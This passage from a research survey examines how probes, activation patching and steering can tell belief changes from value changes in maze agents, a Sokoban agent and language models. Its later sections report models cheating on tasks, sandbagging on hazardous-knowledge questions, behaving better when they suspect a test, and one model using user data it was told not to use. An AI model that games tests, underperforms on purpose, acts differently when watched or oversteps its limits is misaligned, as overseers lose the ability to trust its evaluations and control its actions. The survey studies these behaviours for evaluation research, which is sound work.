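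The model may still use the information at that point despite these failures. A site where a probe can read how decided a model is may be a poor place to change which move it favours, because these are different quantities. The edits left most of the reasoning in place (the median length was 1,480 tokens), so the model could still use it. The researchers also had no direction known to steer this model, so they could not check that their steering method works on it.

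Arghal and colleagues got a similar result when they patched in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer did, but only on the tokens that spell out the grid or on the token just before the answer. Neither patch isolates the represented world state, because patching the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, and the token before the answer may carry the decision.

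### How far to trust the value estimates

The value model predicted 45.2 per cent of the moves made after reasoning and 29.2 per cent of those made without it. With four possible moves, random guessing would get 25 per cent. The moves made without reasoning went in some directions much more often than others, so always guessing the most common direction would probably do better than the model.

As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of model on the best moves instead of the agent's own. In an experiment on a different maze, its accuracy rose from 45.4 to 96.0 per cent. The activations therefore contain enough information to rank moves by how well they serve the task, but the values fitted to the agent's choices capture those choices poorly.

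A deeper problem is that g(s), like the value of a door, depends on what the agent expects to happen next. If a cue made the agent believe that the key did not fit the door, the method would count this as a change in values. The fitting procedure also assumes that the agent knows its true state, so any mistaken belief that regularly affects its moves will also affect the estimated values.

Neither study varied a context cue while keeping the options the same, so neither has a reversal to explain. In the closest case, Arghal and colleagues put a key in a maze with no door to open. The agent picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. When the maze had two equally short routes, with a key on one, the agent collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. The agent may have had a drive to collect keys, learned from text about games, or it may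 have believed that it would need one, because the prompt explained that keys open doors. The map probe had no category for keys and could not have distinguished these explanations.

### Crossing the estimates

The same method could help explain a reversal. The design below is a proposed extension that neither study ran, and its numbers are invented. The experimenter would estimate the agent's belief and values with and without the cue, then pair each belief with each set of values to see which pairs predict the reversal.

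In the two-door example, the agent goes left without the blue light and right with it. The table gives the predicted value of going left minus that of going right, so a negative number means the agent is predicted to go right. In the third column, the light lowers the probability of food from 0.8 to 0.7 and raises the value of water from 0.6 to 0.75.

| Estimates used | Belief change | Drive activation | Some of each | Output rule |
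|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief and values without the light | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Belief with the light, values without it | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Belief without the light, values with it | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Belief and values with the light | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.20 |

Belief change is enough to explain the reversal if changing only the belief turns the number negative, and drive activation is enough if changing only the values does. In the third column, neither change is enough alone. Changing the belief lowers the number by 0.10 and changing the values lowers it by 0.15, for a total of 0.25. (If the light also changed the value of food, the size of each part would depend on which change came first, and the experimenter could average over the two orders.) With an output rule, every combination predicts left, but the agent goes right, which leaves a belief-action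 gap R of 0.20.

The experimenter has to fit the values using the agent's decoded belief, not the true state. Lowering the agent's estimate of the probability of food from 0.8 to 0.4 has the same effect on its choices as raising the value of water to 1.0, so an experimenter who assumed the estimate was still 0.8 would mistake the change in belief for drive activation.

Errors in the probe cause the same problem. If the light really raised the value of water to 0.9, but the probe wrongly reported that the probability of food had dropped to 0.5, the fitted value of water would stay at 0.6 and the results would not show the drive. The crossed estimates therefore cannot be more accurate than the belief probe, and a position probe that is right 13.1 per cent of the time would not be good enough.

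An output rule can also be mistaken for a drive, because a flexible value model fitted to choices made under the light will assign a higher value to whatever is on the right. Swapping the food and water helps here too. The experimenter could give values only to food and water, swap their positions in half of the fitting trials, and keep the reversal itself out of the fit.

The agent also needs something to be uncertain about, and a fully visible maze offers little. Arghal and colleagues tried mazes where cells stayed hidden until the agent came near. The model ran into walls and headed for known dead ends, and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking also retraced its steps unnecessarily. Newer models may do better, but hiding only one fact, such as which of two doors leads to food, would avoid the problem.

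## Patching activations in agents trained by reinforcement learning

Activation patching relies less on a probe's output than the crossed estimates do, because the experimenter changes the activations and the agent's own network then produces the choice.

### How much of the reversal a patch removes

To test whether the blue light reverses the choice by changing the agent's beliefs, an experimenter can patch the world-state activations from a run without the light into a run with it, and measure how much of the reversal disappears. Suppose the agent goes right with probability 0.1 without the light, 0.9 with it, and 0.3 with both the light and the patch. The patch then removes

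(0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.6 / 0.8 = 75 per cent

of the effect. The calculation comes from mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause among the routes it takes. The change from 0.1 to 0.9 is the *total effect* of the light, and the part that runs through the patched activations is the *indirect effect*. If those activations carry the represented world state and nothing else, belief change accounts for 75 per cent of the reversal. The rest comes from a drive, an output rule or a belief that the patch missed.

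A share near zero is consistent with a drive or an output rule, but a patch that misses the agent's representation of the world state would give the same result. A positive control helps here too, because the same kind of patch should undo a reversal caused by an informative cue.

The shares for different causes need not add up to 100 per cent. In the earlier case, the light lowers *p* to 0.7 and raises the value of water to 0.75. If the agent always takes the better door, restoring either the belief or the value alone sends it left again, so each patch removes the whole reversal and the shares add up to 200 per cent. If the experimenter instead inserts only one of the two changes into a run without the light, the agent still goes left, so each share is zero.

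Part of this problem comes from the scale used to measure the effects. Under the softmax rule with τ at 0.1, the log odds of going right rise from −2 without the light to 0.5 with it. Restoring the belief lowers them by 1 and restoring the value lowers them by 1.5, so the belief's share is 40 per cent and the value's is 60 per cent. Inserting the changes gives the same shares. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, also measure the effects of patches in log odds. In log odds, the 75 per cent in the first example becomes 69 per cent.

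Log odds do not help when a belief and a weight multiply each other. If the light halves both the believed probability of food and the weight on food, the left door's worth falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Restoring the original belief raises it to 0.4, which recovers a third of the loss. Inserting the changed belief without the light lowers it from 0.8 to 0.4, which is two thirds of the loss. The experimenter should report the results from both directions.

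A patch can also replace too much. The problem with replacing the whole last layer arises at any *complete cut*, which Tanyel and Ayvaz define as a site that carries everything about the input that can affect the output, such as all the positions in one layer of a transformer. Patching there always gives a share of 100 per cent. A smaller patch has the same problem if it includes the network's record of the light, because removing that record removes the reversal whether the light acted on a belief or on a drive. One remedy is to take the patch from another room where the light is also on but other evidence puts *p* at 0.8, which leaves the record of the light in place. If the agent now goes left, the restored belief must have changed the choice.

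### A maze agent with two destinations

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the main early example of such work on a reward-trained agent. It studied one of 15 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and receives an image of the maze at every step. In training, reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the episode. The cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block at the top right during training, but in the tests it could be anywhere. The agent then sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

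Mini and colleagues looked at mazes with a *decision square*, where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would have that accuracy. A regression on three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of the mazes, making 38 per cent fewer errors than that baseline. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close to the top-right corner and when it was close to the decision square, both along the path and in a straight line.

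The straight-line distance is the surprising feature, because each maze has only one route between any two squares, and an agent that simply discounts delayed rewards would respond to the number of steps on that route. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that visual closeness to the cheese activates the pursuit of it. The evidence is thin, though, since dropping this feature lowered the accuracy only to 81.7 per cent. In regressions on 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, its coefficient was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one, while the other two features had negative coefficients in all 13. A false belief could also produce this pattern if the network estimates the length of a route partly from straight-line distance.

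The other destination is hard to define. In some mazes the agent reached neither the cheese nor the corner. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) found that a maze-trained network consistently moved towards the top right even when the maze contained no goal. The agent may have a drive to reach the corner or a learned rule to move up and right.

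These mazes also don't produce a reversal in the strict sense. The agent's choice changes when the cheese moves, but the move also changes the world and the effort each option takes, so the cheese's position is not an information-free cue. The edits to the network are more useful here because they leave the maze unchanged.

### Where the cheese is, or how much it counts

Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly follows the layout of the image. They looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 channels whose high values move with the cheese.

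They then replaced these 11 channels with their values from a different maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The second figure measures the small effect of whatever the patch carries besides the cheese's location.

The result is less favourable on a finer measure, the average change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. The patch changed these probabilities by 1.26 per cent when the donor maze was random and by 0.88 per cent when its cheese was in the same place, so most of the average change did not depend on where the cheese was. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent, which shows no effect of the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues point out that such an average can't distinguish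 many trivial changes from a few important ones.

Any edit that changes the agent's route could do so by changing either the network's representation of the cheese's location or how strongly the agent pursues the cheese. These two explanations predict different results.

| Test | The edit changes where the agent represents cheese | The edit changes how strongly it pursues cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Read the cheese's location from later layers | The readout changes | The readout stays the same |
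| Apply the edit to a maze with cheese elsewhere | It has little effect on the pursuit of that cheese | It affects that pursuit too |
| Apply an attracting edit to a maze without cheese | The agent goes to the edited spot | The edit has nothing to act on |

The simplest edit sets one activation in one of the cheese channels, channel 55, to +5.5 and leaves the other 32,767 activations in the layer alone. The agent then often goes to the part of the maze that corresponds to the edited position, ignoring the real cheese. To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to each target:

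(π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ)^(1/n)

On 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These scores correspond to a 1.3 and a 2.6 per cent chance, respectively, of walking a ten-step path without a detour. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of detecting cheese.

The edit attracts the agent even in a maze without cheese, so it must do more than strengthen the agent's pursuit of cheese it already represents. The activation could still mean "go here" rather than "cheese is here", because the cheese was almost always at the agent's destination during training. But the agent sometimes ignores the edited spot, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. This is evidence against the "go here" reading, because the agent should be less likely to ignore an activation that sets its destination.

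The second edit is a *cheese vector*, the layer's activations in a maze with cheese minus those in the same maze without it:

c = h(cheese, start) − h(no cheese, start)

Both sets of activations come from the agent's starting square, but the experimenters subtract *c* at every square. At the starting square, the subtraction leaves exactly h(no cheese, start), so it has the same effect as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a maze without cheese. Its effect at other squares is less predictable. At the median decision square, the probability of the move towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

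Mini and colleagues introduce subtracting the vector as a way to weaken the pursuit of cheese, but their tests suggest that it changes the network's representation of where the cheese is. The vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, whereas a general loss of interest in cheese should apply wherever the cheese is. Adding the vector doesn't make the agent more likely to seek cheese. This is expected if the vector only signals that cheese is present, because the network has already detected it. In some mazes, subtracting the vector has the same effect as removing the cheese, but in at least one it does not.

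A third edit is a better candidate for drive activation. Mini and colleagues altered a maze so that the agent could reach a square further up in the top right, then subtracted the network's activations in the original maze from those in the altered one. Adding the resulting vector made the agent more likely to go to the top-right corner, and the vector often worked in other mazes. They suggest that the vector raises the priority of the corner. But the two mazes differed in layout, so the vector may instead make the network represent an open path at the top right. Reading the walls near the corner from later layers, with and without the edit, would help to distinguish these explanations. Mini and colleagues did not run this test on any of the edits.

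A fault in perception can easily be mistaken for a preference. Langosco and colleagues also found that maze agents seemed to prefer colour when offered one object with the goal's colour and another with its shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of the task. They conclude that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Such an agent may not register the other object as a goal at all.

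### Cheese that the agent detects and ignores

An informal follow-up on the network from the 2023 study compared what probes can read with what affects behaviour. It used mazes without inner walls, so only the positions of the agent and the cheese varied. The cheese changed the agent's moves when it was close but had almost no effect when it was far away. If that was because the network no longer represented the distant cheese's position, probes on the later layers should have failed at those distances.

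Logistic regressions on the activations predicted whether the maze contained cheese almost perfectly at most layers, and with 90 per cent accuracy at the final layer, which produces the move. In the layer with the 11 cheese channels, a single activation was enough to predict this. But the size of the difference that cheese made to the activations depended on distance. In the later layers, it was large when the agent was next to the cheese and much smaller when the agent was about four squares away along the diagonal.

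This is the closest the maze studies come to the pattern that drive activation predicts, because the network represents the cheese's presence throughout, but how much the cheese influences its choice depends on the context. The probe was a weak test of belief because it detected only whether there was cheese somewhere, and the network could represent that without representing which way the cheese lies from a distant square. A convolutional layer combines information only from neighbouring positions, which may make that direction harder to compute over long distances. The follow-up also trained a probe for the distance between agent and cheese, which explained 98 per cent of the variance at the layer with the cheese channels, but it did not probe for direction.

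It also made no edits to show which of these signals the agent uses. Mazes without inner walls are very unlike the mazes the network was trained on. In such a maze without cheese, the agent preferred the top right only near the edges and other corners, and moved without a clear direction in the middle. This fits a collection of local movement rules better than a single drive to reach the top right corner.

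### Changing the represented state in a text world

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) had already edited the world state represented in two early language models, BART and T5. The models were not trained by reinforcement learning, but the experiment is a clearer case of a choice that follows a belief. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on text that describes several beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The models had to predict a sensible next instruction, which should not, for instance, drain a beaker that is already empty.

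A linear probe on T5 recovered the final contents of 75.5 per cent of beakers, compared with 62.7 per cent for assuming that nothing had changed. The probe got every beaker right in only 14.3 per cent of texts. On a second set of texts from a simulated adventure game, it recovered the complete state 53.8 per cent of the time.

For the edit, Li and colleagues wrote pairs of texts with the same starting contents. One text ended with the first beaker being emptied, and the other with the second. They ran the model on the first text, but replaced its activations for the words that introduced the second beaker with the activations from the second text. If those activations encode the second beaker's contents, the model should treat both beakers as empty, a situation neither text described.

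After the patch, T5's continuations made sense with both beakers empty 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the two texts without the patch. Its continuations were compatible with an empty second beaker 40.8 per cent of the time for the first text, 84.5 per cent for the first text with the patch, and 87.2 per cent for the second text. By this mediation calculation, the patch reproduced (84.5 − 40.8) / (87.2 − 40.8), or 94 per cent, of the effect of reading that the second beaker had been emptied. For BART the share was 65 per cent.

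The patch could also have carried something simpler, such as a signal that the text had just dealt with the second beaker, which would discourage the model from mentioning it again. Filling the beaker in the second text instead of emptying it would test this. The model should still avoid the beaker if the patch carries only the simpler signal, but should be free to use it if the patch carries the fact that the beaker is full.

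Li and colleagues ran the edit only on the beakers, and only on text generated from templates. Feng and colleagues later swapped the binding between names and countries more precisely, by exchanging a few dimensions instead of whole activations.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Some activations that control behaviour encode neither the present state of the world nor the value of an outcome. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The agent's network has no built-in model of its environment, but it processes each position three times before moving.

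Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer for both. The labels came from what the agent went on to do. The probes did far better than similar probes on the raw board, so the network must have computed much of the agent's future route in advance. When the experimenters held the agent still for five steps at the start of a level, the probes' predictions became more accurate as the network continued to process the position.

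Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses these representations by building levels with a short and a long route to the same place. The agent normally takes the short route. At each step, they added the probe's "never" vector at squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had set off along it. They counted the intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

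| Layer | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The experimenters tried five random vectors similar in size to the trained ones. The random vectors' success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but the trained vectors still did much better, especially in the third layer.

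The edit changes a *plan*, a sequence of possible future actions. A plan depends on both the agent's beliefs and its drives. It changes in the same way whether the agent comes to believe that the short route is blocked or comes to value something on the long one. Restoring the original plan would undo the reversal in either case, so finding that 100 per cent of the reversal is mediated by the plan does not favour either explanation.

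This makes it risky to treat a probe for future events as a probe for the state of the world. If the probe predicts that no box will cross a square, the network may represent the square as blocked, or the agent may just plan to go another way. The edit is ambiguous in the same way, because the "never" vector might make the network represent the short route as impassable. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the edit changed the decoded plan, but they do not report a probe for walls. If the readout of the walls stayed the same while the plan changed, a false belief about walls could not explain the new route.

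Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a second game and a second type of network, but leave open whether other kinds of agents plan this way. In the much larger language model that moved through a text maze, adding a direction for a particular move worked no better than adding a random direction.

### When a patch creates the effect it measures

A patch can change the agent's choice through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen when the experimenter replaces only part of an activation.

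Suppose a layer of the door agent has two directions. The value along the first is +1 without the blue light and −1 with it, but nothing later in the network uses it. A nonzero value along the second would send the agent left, but the value is 0 with or without the light. Restoring the whole activation therefore changes only the first value, and the agent still goes right.

Now suppose the experimenter patches only the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The stored activation has a component of 1/√2 along v and the current one has −1/√2, a difference of √2. The patch adds this difference along v:

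(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, and the agent goes left. The patch has activated a direction that played no part in the original choice, though the result looks as if it had restored the belief behind that choice. Makelov and colleagues call such a route a *dormant pathway*.

Makelov and colleagues found real examples of misleading patches with *distributed alignment search*, a method that trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in a chosen way. In a task where a language model must identify which of two people receives something, the method found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names. But the direction was in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that further tests confirmed was part of the computation, and they argue that patches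 there are less likely to mislead.

Other researchers disputed the explanation by dormant pathways. Tanyel and Ayvaz later noted that, in an earlier study, patching a learned direction for sentiment scored 109.8 per cent, while patching the whole state scored exactly 100 per cent. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In the door example, patching the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, gives (0, −1), which pushes the agent right as strongly as the first patch pushed it left. The two effects cancel, so patching the whole activation does nothing.

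Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the training objective. The usual objective keeps rewarding a direction for changing the output more, so training selects parts of the state whose effects the other parts would normally offset. When they trained the direction to match the total effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. They patched the residual stream, and at most sites there too, directions trained in the usual way had a larger effect than the whole-state patch, which makes the residual stream look less safe than it did in 2023.

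An experimenter who finds that a learned patch removes 75 per cent of a reversal should also try replacing the whole activation at the same site. If that removes only 10 per cent, most of the 75 per cent may come from the way the patch was trained. But replacing the whole activation can transfer more than the world state. It can also miss a component that matters, because backup components that are normally inactive sometimes take over when an experimenter disables another part of the network.

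These faults affect the game-playing agents differently. Mini and colleagues chose the cheese channels by looking at them, and Bush and colleagues trained their probes to predict moves, so neither selected a direction for its effect on the output. But Mini and colleagues tuned the strength of the channel 55 edit on one maze to make it work, and the value they used, +5.5, may take the network outside its normal range. They also exchanged channels between mazes, using values that the network produced itself, although the combination may still be unusual.

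Finding where a network stores a fact may not show where to change it. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that small edits to a language model's weights could change a fact whether or not the edited layer appeared to store it. Makelov and colleagues explain this by showing that patching a single direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so the edit, like the patch, can work by activating a dormant pathway. If editing a layer makes the door agent go left under the blue light, the agent's belief about the food may have been stored in another layer, or may never have changed.

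## When a cue changes whether the model thinks it is being tested

A language model may act differently when it recognizes signs that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. It is the main candidate for a reversal caused by belief, because the cue carries real information about the model's situation.

Tentative results in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggest that adding one line to a prompt can change whether a model thinks it is being tested. peralice gave two of Anthropic's models a task on which they could cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when a line at the start of the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The earlier Fable 5.1's cheating rate hardly changed, falling from 57 to 53 per cent.

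A change in belief could produce this change without altering what the model values. Suppose cheating is worth 1 to the model in ordinary use and −2 in a test that penalises it, while honest work is worth 0.4 in both. If the model thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of such a test, cheating is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so it cheats. At 60 per cent, cheating is worth 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, so it works honestly. But the added line could instead bring good conduct to the model's attention, leaving the probability at 10 per cent and raising the worth of honest work to 0.9, above the 0.7 for cheating.

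### Beliefs about what the test measures

Knowing that a model expects a test may not be enough to predict its behaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases of real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases.

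The models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the text. A probe that detects only whether the model expects a test could give the same reading in both groups. The comparison doesn't prove that the guess caused the behaviour, because a suspicious-looking warning could both prompt the wrong guess and be harder to trust.

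### Probes for evaluation awareness

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For the probe they used in most of their experiments, each training pair asked the model whether it was aware of being evaluated, with one prompt ending in the answer "yes" and the other in "no". The probe's direction is the difference between the average activations for the two answers.

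The probe was tested on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, which contains prompts labelled as testing or deployment (ordinary use). It reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions at the same layer, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. The layer was chosen using the same data, so 0.816 may be slightly too high. The probe also classified most prompts from three of four existing deception tests as test-like.

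Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their direction from 16 pairs of prompts that describe the same task as coming from either a real user or an AI evaluator. They applied it to six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At the best layer, the direction separated real user conversations from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, which random directions did not match. At several other layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5.

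### A test or a test-like style

The probes may be detecting the style of the prompts. In the dataset that Nguyen and colleagues used, the testing examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment examples are real user requests. They controlled for length and special characters, but the probe could still be responding to the multiple-choice format. The probe also misclassified some real users' mathematics questions as tests.

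*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated format from context on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It compared four groups of prompts: benchmark questions, ordinary user requests, user requests that another language model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of dialogues. Devbunova trained a standard probe on only the first two groups and a paired probe on all four. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as an evaluation.

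| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications follow the prompt's format almost perfectly. Devbunova's test does not establish her conclusion that the paired probe has learned the context instead. The opening lines of conversations give little sign of being part of a test, yet the paired probe classified every one as an evaluation. Since it had trained on lines from the same benchmark, it may have learned to recognise that source. It could also have recognised the rewritten requests by the style of the model that rewrote them. A stricter test would use new sources and keep each prompt's wording and format the same, changing only a separate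 piece of evidence about whether the model is being tested.

The choice of training prompts affects a probe's direction even when the tasks are identical. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, combined six descriptions of an evaluation with six descriptions of ordinary use, giving 36 probe directions per model. Two directions built from the same pair of descriptions but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. For different pairs of descriptions, the similarity averaged 0.3749.

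The description of ordinary use chosen for a probe can change the conclusion of a study. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the probe's score and model size was +0.94 with one such description and −0.82 with another, with the description of the evaluation unchanged. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variation in scores. A direction built to contain no information about evaluation still recovered a substantial part of every published score Noël examined. The models in the main experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, and Noël does not claim that models fail to represent being tested. But an experimenter who finds that a cue moves one test readout should check whether it also moves readouts built from other descriptions.

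### Steering a model that hides what it knows

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether their direction affects *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Llama answered 58.6 per cent of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, and 15.6 per cent when a prompt had it sandbag. They measured how much of this loss each intervention recovered:

recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

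Steering along the probe direction recovered less than 5 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model does not use this representation when it sandbags on these questions.

They had more success with features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. The best feature recovered 25 per cent, but a control feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8 per cent.

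Both figures correspond to accuracies close to the 25 per cent that random guessing would produce on four-option questions. A recovery of 25 per cent gives an accuracy of 15.6 + 0.25 × 43.0 = 26.4 per cent, and the emoticon feature's recovery gives 25.0 per cent. An accuracy of 15.6 per cent is well below chance, which suggests that the model was using its knowledge to avoid correct answers. Any disturbance that stopped it doing so could raise its accuracy to about 25 per cent without changing whether it expected a test.

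Adding a sentence to the prompt to make the model aware of deployment recovered 83 per cent, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 51 per cent and can't be explained by guessing. The sentence may have changed the model's belief about its situation, or the model may have taken it as an instruction to stop sandbagging.

### A model trained to act differently under test

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently under test, so they knew in advance that there was a reversal to explain. According to Devbunova, they found a direction in the model's activations whose removal suppressed the trained behaviour. But this kind of training could also teach a model a rule for what to output when it sees signs of a test. Removing the direction that triggers the rule would then suppress the behaviour even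 if the model had no belief about being tested.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* addresses this problem with separate probes for a trained model's recognition of its situation and for its choice of action. Steering along one of the situation probes made the model act more as it did under evaluation, without a proportional increase in statements that it was being tested. This is consistent with a belief that affects behaviour without appearing in the text. However, in a model trained to link situation and action, a situation probe could instead be detecting the cue that triggers an output rule.

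Heidari and colleagues steered four ordinary models towards evaluation by adding a vector to their activations, then measured whether the models wrote about being tested. On a scale from 0 to 3, the largest average increases ranged from about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B to 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, and the results for Qwen3-32B were irregular. At full strength, the vector was as large as the average activation, and some combinations of strength and layer made Qwen3-32B return empty answers. Since the vector came from prompts that mention an evaluator, steering may have made the models more likely to write about evaluation without making them expect to be evaluated.

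### Measurements in system cards

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which describes how Anthropic tested the model, reports experiments that suppressed several directions related to evaluation awareness. Some were sparse-autoencoder features, including one labelled "Fake or suspicious content". Others came from pairs of contrasting statements, such as one describing a simulated test and one describing an ordinary conversation with a user.

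The effect on behaviour depended on the scenario. In the main set of *honeypots*, scenarios that offer the model an opportunity to misbehave, suppressing some of the directions increased harmful or unethical actions, but not above the earlier Claude Sonnet 4's rate of roughly 11 per cent. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested every time and never misbehaved without suppression. With suppression, it misbehaved in one or a few of the 50 cases. In tests involving financial crime, suppression reduced mentions of testing in some cases, but the model never misbehaved.

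Anthropic also had an automated auditor hold longer conversations with the model, starting from 50 prompts. Suppressing at least two of the directions increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The strongest effects were significantly larger than those from suppressing random sparse-autoencoder features at the same strength, so general disruption does not explain them. But a random feature is unlikely to affect caution or obedience, so this control does not show that the directions act through a belief about being tested.

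In one transcript, with the "Fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 used real user data that it had been told not to use, and wrote that doing so violated the policy. This suggests that it did not have a false belief about the rules. It may have stopped suspecting a test, or it may have cared less about the violation.

To find out whether such features matter without steering, Anthropic checked whether four of them predicted an earlier model version's behavior in ten responses to each of 100 honeypot prompts. When the model did not mention a test, the features predicted misbehavior better than chance, but only weakly. They predicted it even less well when measured on the prompt alone.

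Later cards report mostly modest effects. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, describes modest increases in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card in *Evaluation Awareness* describe the same kind of increase, but limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. They also report that awareness and misbehaviour were positively correlated across six steering conditions. If awareness restrained the model, one would expect a negative correlation, like the noisy trend in the Sonnet 4.5 audits. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the behavioural effects so far are only modest.

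The newest figures come from a different method, described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator uses interpretability tools to examine each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

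These percentages combine a readout with a judgement about its effect, so they don't measure belief separately from behaviour. They also don't show whether the model would have behaved better or worse if it hadn't suspected a test. cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of that effect.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead looks for reasoning about grading and reward in the model's written chain of thought. What a model writes may be a poor guide to the internal readout. Heidari and colleagues found a rank correlation between the two of at most 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of six models it was below the peak for random directions. However, their design made a strong correlation unlikely, because every prompt came from the same benchmark and at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses expressed no awareness of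 being tested.

### Belief, caution or compliance

Suppressing a direction for suspicious content could make a model less cautious about everything, including harmful requests. The Sonnet 4.5 audits fit this explanation, because the additional misbehaviour came from the model passively complying with harmful instructions and being swayed by leading scenarios, not from pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic accepts that its directions may combine evaluation awareness with alignment, but considers this less likely because the contrasting statements don't mention good or bad behaviour. A direction built from neutral statements can still affect how the model treats a harmful request.

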